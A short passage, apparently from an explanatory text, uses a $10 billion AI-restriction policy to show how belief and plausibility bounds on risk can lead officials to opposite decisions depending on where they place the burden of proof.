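Reporting both belief and plausibility gives information that a single probability leaves out, but it may not settle a decision. The $10 billion policy breaks even at 1%, and the expert with great ignorance has a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. An official who thinks advocates of restrictions must prove their case could cite the belief and reject the policy, while one who thinks AI companies must prove their systems are safe could cite the plausibility and adopt it.
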